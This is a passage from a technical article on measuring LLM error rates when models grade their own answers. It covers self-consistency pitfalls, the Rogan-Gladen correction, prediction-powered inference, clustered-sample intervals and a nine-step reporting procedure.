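The full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself the most, reaching 80% agreement on 77% of the questions in this analysis, but 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it gave a confident wrong answer to everyone who ran them. Because it agreed with itself so often, its agreement did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

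Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A few of the supposed errors may also be mistakes in the answer key.

A smaller check on Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.74, higher than any in the main audit, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more often than Sonnet did, but its correlation was 0.44 and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The main audit didn't include models trained to reason at length, so its percentages may not apply to them.

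Ding also compared repeated-sample agreement with P(True), a form of self-grading that uses the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.19 for P(True). The sample is too small to show which measure is better, but neither would be a good reason to trust an answer.

Agreement is more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus emerged. This took 60% fewer samples on average without increasing the error rate of the final answers.

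### When the majority is wrong

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and use the most common answer. This works if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common of many answers will almost always be wrong, which is worse than asking once.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of 198 hard science problems, 57% of them for a small Qwen model and 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few of the other problems.

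Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked why samples agree on wrong answers. The simplest explanation is that the model has a fixed preference on each question, like a loaded die, and each sample is an independent throw. They tested this on runs of 32 or 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong:

1. They took the other runs on the same question and calculated how often the model gave each answer.
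2. They simulated new runs of independent samples with those probabilities, and kept the simulated runs whose most common answer was wrong.
3. They divided the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

For example, if 80% of samples agree in the real runs and 72% in the simulated ones, the ratio is 0.9, so a fixed preference accounts for nine tenths of the agreement.

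For five newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.06 on both GPQA and AIME, so a fixed preference was enough to explain the wrong consensus. For the GPT-4.1 models, it was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME.

This difference between the two groups of models may come from how they were sampled rather than from the models themselves. The GPT-4.1 data are the ones Ding audited, and the people who collected them wrote their own prompts. A model's preference may therefore have changed from one run to the next, which would make the samples within a run more alike. Zhang and colleagues did their own sampling of the open models, using a single prompt, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the sampling.

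If a model's samples are like throws of a loaded die, taking more of them gives a better estimate of which answers the model favors, but no new evidence about which answer is right. Even at the highest levels of agreement, the GPT-4.1 models were right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

### Why a stable misconception passes every self-check

A model with a stable misconception can get a perfect score on the 2025 test, as the p-value example showed, and the 2026 suite has the same weakness. Suppose a model has learned that ibuprofen doesn't interact with antidepressants. If asked for an example of a safe drug combination, it can name this pair and later confirm that the example is valid. The test counts this as consistent, although the advice is dangerous.

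A self-check can show that a model is using two different interpretations of a concept, but if the model uses only one, the check can't show whether it is correct. In the notation of the 2025 study, let $f$ be the model's interpretation and $f^*$ the correct one. When asked for a valid example, the model writes some $x$ for which $f(x)=1$. When asked to judge that example, it applies $f$ again and gets 1. Neither step uses $f^*$, so the result is the same whether or not $f$ is correct.

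A model that is unsure about the interaction will warn some patients and not others, and may reject its own answers. It scores lower on a consistency test but gives better advice than the model with the stable misconception. This could be another reason the more consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such stable errors are and how well different methods detect them. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer at temperature zero and in 15 further samples. They tested models from 2024, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on trivia and science questions.

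A method that looks for variation between samples was good at detecting errors that varied. Given a wrong answer and a right one, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, the rate fell to between 36% and 54%, which is no better than guessing. The rate for P(True), the self-grading method, fell from 67–85% to 53–75%.

So self-grading still caught some of the errors that a model made every time. In those cases the model must have had some information against its answer that it used only when judging, so an error that recurs in every sample is not always a misconception that the judge shares. A different model may also help, because models often don't share each other's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

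Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. If this pattern holds for newer models, self-checks will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose that in 100 answers a small model makes 20 errors and a larger one makes 8, and that 5 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Checks based on repeated samples could find up to 15 of the small model's 20 errors, but only 3 of the larger model's 8.

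## How can a self-graded failure rate be checked and corrected?

To find errors that a model both makes and approves, we need information from outside the model, but people don't have to grade every answer. If they label a sample of answers as right or wrong, we can measure how often the judge misses errors and how often it rejects correct answers. We can then use these two rates to estimate the share of wrong answers from the share the judge disagrees with.

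### The correction formula

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical screening. A cheap test misses some cases and flags some healthy people, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who have the disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

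Let $d$ be the share of ordinary answers that the judge rejects. As before, $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $s$ is the judge's sensitivity and $c$ is its specificity. Solving the earlier equation $d = es + (1-e)(1-c)$ for $e$ gives

$$e=\frac{d-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

Take the earlier example with $d=0.105$, $s=0.6$ and $c=0.95$. The numerator is 0.105 − 0.05 = 0.055 and the denominator is 0.55, so the estimate is 0.10, which is the true share of wrong answers. (Lee and colleagues count "correct" as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is $c$ here, and their specificity is $s$.)

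The formula becomes unstable when the judge can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With $s=0.15$ and $c=0.95$, the denominator, $s+c-1$, is only 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in $d$ moves the estimate by ten. If the judge rejects 60 out of 1,000 answers, the estimated error rate is 10%, and if it rejects 70, the estimate is 20%. Chance can easily produce a difference of ten rejections. In the trivia study by Oh and colleagues, the denominator was even smaller for PaLM 2, a 2023 model, at 0.07.

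For a very accurate model, the estimate depends mostly on $c$. If 1% of the answers are wrong, $s=0.8$ and $c=0.95$, the judge rejects 5.75% of all answers. A researcher who uses 0.96 for $c$ instead of 0.95 will estimate an error rate of 2.3%, more than twice the true rate.

### Why the labels must come from the model's own answers

Taking $s$ and $c$ from a published test of the same model as a judge would be less work, but the values may not apply to self-grading, because a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it grades and such tests often use other models' answers. In the trivia study, for example, $s$ and $c$ for GPT-4 (2023) came mostly from other models' answers. Combining them with GPT-4's 7.7% rejection rate for its own answers gives an error rate below −20%, compared with a true rate of 12%.

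Borrowed error rates can also make the more accurate model look worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, on which Gemma 3 12B was 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, $s+c-1$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The uncorrected grades put Gemma 13 points behind. A correction that used the same $s$ and $c$ for both models put it 33 points behind, because the formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by $s+c-1$.

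Labels from an older version of a model can mislead in the same way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents on real software issues, with the projects' own tests as the reference. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because the calculation failed in about a quarter of the resampled datasets.

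Li also found that judges accepted a larger share of failed patches when the agent was more capable. The judges included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the problem isn't limited to older models. If the same holds for self-grading, a sensitivity measured on last year's model will be too high for this year's. Upgrading the model also changes the judge in a self-graded test, which is another reason to measure $s$ and $c$ again.

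### Can altered answers replace human labels?

Planting errors in answers can provide labels without hand-grading. If each altered answer contains a real error, the share that the judge rejects is its sensitivity to planted errors. This may overstate how well it catches its own errors, which models often find harder to catch than planted ones.

The model in the earlier example caught 80% of planted errors but only 10% of its own. It rejected 8.4% of its ordinary answers, and $c$ was 0.92. The formula gives the true error rate of 20% with $s=0.10$, but gives 0.6% with $s=0.80$.

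Unlike the potemkin rate, such an estimate can still serve as a lower bound on the share of wrong answers, apart from sampling error, if planted errors are at least as easy to catch as natural ones and $c$ is right. Even if we assume that the judge catches every error ($s=1$), the first example gives 0.055/0.95, so at least 5.8% of the answers are wrong.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted flaws can need more than automated checking. The researchers had a model write pairs of conversations about a reference document, with a single flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. A verifier model that knew where the flaw should be then checked that it was there and that the document supported everything else. The researchers tested 21 judges, which got credit only if they identified the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A human audit still found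 wrong labels among the pairs that judges found hardest.

Self-graded tests could borrow from this design. When a judge accepts an altered answer, the alteration may not be an error, so people should check those answers first. Researchers could also ask the judge to name the error and count a rejection only if the judge names the planted one. Otherwise a judge that rejects answers for bad reasons will seem sensitive. However, *RankJudge* has no separate category for plain factual errors. The flaws it plants include contradicting an earlier turn and forgetting an instruction, so its results are a poor guide to how often judges catch wrong answers to factual questions.

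Altered answers can stand in for natural errors if people have confirmed that the altered answers are wrong and the model, as judge, catches both kinds at about the same rate. To get natural errors for this comparison, researchers could keep the model's wrong answers to benchmark questions, which the potemkin procedure discards, and have the model grade them without seeing the key. The altered answers are a reasonable substitute if the model rejects, say, 60% of the natural errors and 62% of the altered answers, but not if it rejects 10% and 80%. The check is imperfect because the benchmark questions are multiple-choice and some of the keys are wrong.

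### How precise is the corrected rate?

Researchers estimate $d$, $s$ and $c$ from samples, so a confidence interval has to allow for chance in all three. Lee and colleagues use a formula that, in the notation used here, gives the variance of the estimate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{d(1-d)}{n}+e^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_w}+(1-e)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_r}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and $m_w$ and $m_r$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-labelled sample. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments for sample size. In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, this interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

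Suppose the judge from the first example grades 1,000 answers and rejects 105. People label another 200 answers, chosen at random, and find 20 wrong. The judge rejected 12 of those 20 and accepted 171 of the 180 right ones. Correcting the judge's rejection rate for these mistakes gives an error rate of 10%, with a margin of 7.4 points either way. Counting the 20 wrong answers among the 200, without using the judge, also gives 10%, but with a margin of only 4.2 points.

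Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using human labels alone. If $s$ and $c$ are equal and the model is wrong 10% of the time, both must be above about 93%, even with unlimited judged answers. They also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 from 2026, on people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

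Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the judge's rejection rate and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat e=d+(e_{\text{lab}}-d_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $e_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of labelled answers that people found wrong, and $d_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of those answers that the judge rejected. In the example, people found 20 wrong answers and the judge rejected 21 (12 wrong and 9 right), so the estimate is 10.5% + 10% − 10.5% = 10%.

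A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human count and gives the judge's verdicts a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat e=e_{\text{lab}}+\lambda\,(d-d_{\text{lab}})$$

The weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels, and falls to zero if the verdicts are uninformative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. It also shows that, for right-or-wrong grades, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as the paper's optimal estimator.

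The table compares the methods on the example. It assumes that all the answers are independent.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rejections, uncorrected | 10.5% | ±1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | 10% | ±7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±4.5 |
| 200 human labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | 10% | ±3.6 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin, but that margin covers only chance variation in the judge's rejections. The uncorrected rate is close to the true failure rate here because missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel. If $s$ and $c$ were both 0.8, the uncorrected rate would be 26%, with a margin of 2.7 points.

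In this example, adding 1,000 self-graded answers through PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as 64 extra human labels would. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its grades and human ones is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation here is 0.29, between the two thresholds. For the model that notices only 10% of its own errors, it is below 0.001, so self-grading would add almost nothing to the human labels.

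Arawjo also warns that a judge's close agreement with people doesn't justify skipping the correction. In simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist. For numerical scores, the risk of such false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Presumably, when a judge's scores contain little random noise, even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections automatically, but requires at least 15 human labels.

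Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same share of wrong answers as the unlabelled data. The judge in the example misses 40% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers. If researchers labelled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correction would add 17.5 points and give an error rate of 28% instead of 10%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula is still valid in this case, as long as $s$ and $c$ are the same in the labelled and unlabelled data.

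To check whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from labelled data and uses them in a hypothesis test. A judge may save little human work in comparing two versions of an agent. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%.

Human labels can also improve the detector. Chauhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to combine a model's judgement of its own answer with other signals, such as agreement between repeated samples. The best combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 tests on models from 2024 and 2025, and about 100 labelled answers were enough for some of the gains. Many gains were small. For GPT-4o's code, for example, the chance that the detector ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose from 86% to 88%. Researchers who train a detector this way need separate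 labels to measure its error rates.

### Five questions from one seed

The intervals in the table would be too narrow for the potemkin procedure, because the five related questions from one seed aren't independent. The model may get all five right or all five wrong depending on whether it understands second cousins, for example, so the fifth answer adds little information to the first four.

If every seed has $k$ questions and the results for two questions from the same seed have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

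$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 200 seeds produce 1,000 answers and the correlation is 0.3. The denominator is 2.2, so the answers are worth about 455 independent ones, and the interval for the rejection rate should be about 1.5 times as wide. With a correlation of 1, they would be worth only 200. Mancoridis and colleagues give a standard error of 0.06 for GPT-4o's potemkin rate, but their main text doesn't explain how they treated questions from the same seed. If they treated them as independent and the correlation was 0.3, the standard error should be about 0.09.

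Researchers can calculate the interval by resampling whole seeds. They draw seeds at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test, keep all the questions from each one, and recalculate the failure rate. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Li resampled whole tasks this way. Fiedler also recommends resampling in units that match the test's design, though that study doesn't cover dependent test questions. Arawjo's simulations suggest avoiding this method with fewer than 100 items, so a test should have at least 100 seeds. If several seeds are about the same concept, researchers should resample concepts instead.

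Writing fewer questions per seed may give more information per query. Five questions from one seed take 22 queries. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 2.3 independent questions, which is nearly ten queries per independent question. Writing only one question per seed takes six queries, and is more efficient whenever the correlation is above about 0.09.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps would let readers interpret a self-graded failure rate. The numbers continue the example of the judge that rejected 105 of 1,000 ordinary answers.

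1. Report the share of ordinary answers that the judge rejected (105 of 1,000) and the share of altered answers that it accepted (say, 400 of 1,000). Keep the two figures separate and don't double them.

2. Have the judge grade each answer at least three times in fresh queries. Use the majority verdict, and report how often the verdicts differed. Repetition won't remove biases, such as the preference for the answer in second position that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found in GPT-4's verdicts.

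3. Draw a random sample of rejected answers and another of accepted answers, with no more than one answer per seed. Two people who know the subject should label them without seeing the verdicts, as in the audit by Chauhan and colleagues. They should be able to mark a question as having no single right answer. They should also resolve their disagreements, because a few labelling errors can swamp the result for a model that is rarely wrong.

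4. Weight each sample by the size of the group it came from. Suppose people find that 29 of 50 rejected answers and 7 of 150 accepted answers are wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.105 × 29/50 + 0.895 × 7/150, or about 10%, with a margin of roughly 3.5 points if the answers are independent. Without weights, 36 wrong answers out of 200 would suggest 18%, because the audit includes a disproportionate number of rejected answers.

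5. Use the same labels to estimate $s$ and $c$, here about 0.59 and 0.95, and report both with intervals. If $s+c-1$ is close to zero, rely on the human labels and don't apply the Rogan-Gladen formula.

6. Have people check a sample of the altered answers, especially those the judge accepted, and report how many were actually wrong.

7. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole seeds, and state which sources of chance they cover: the choice of questions, the human labels or repeated grading.

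8. Add a baseline, ideally from people who take the same test. A cheaper option is to have an outside model grade the same answers, although it may share some of the model's errors.

9. Give the exact model version, the prompts and the date of the test, and repeat the audit for every new version.
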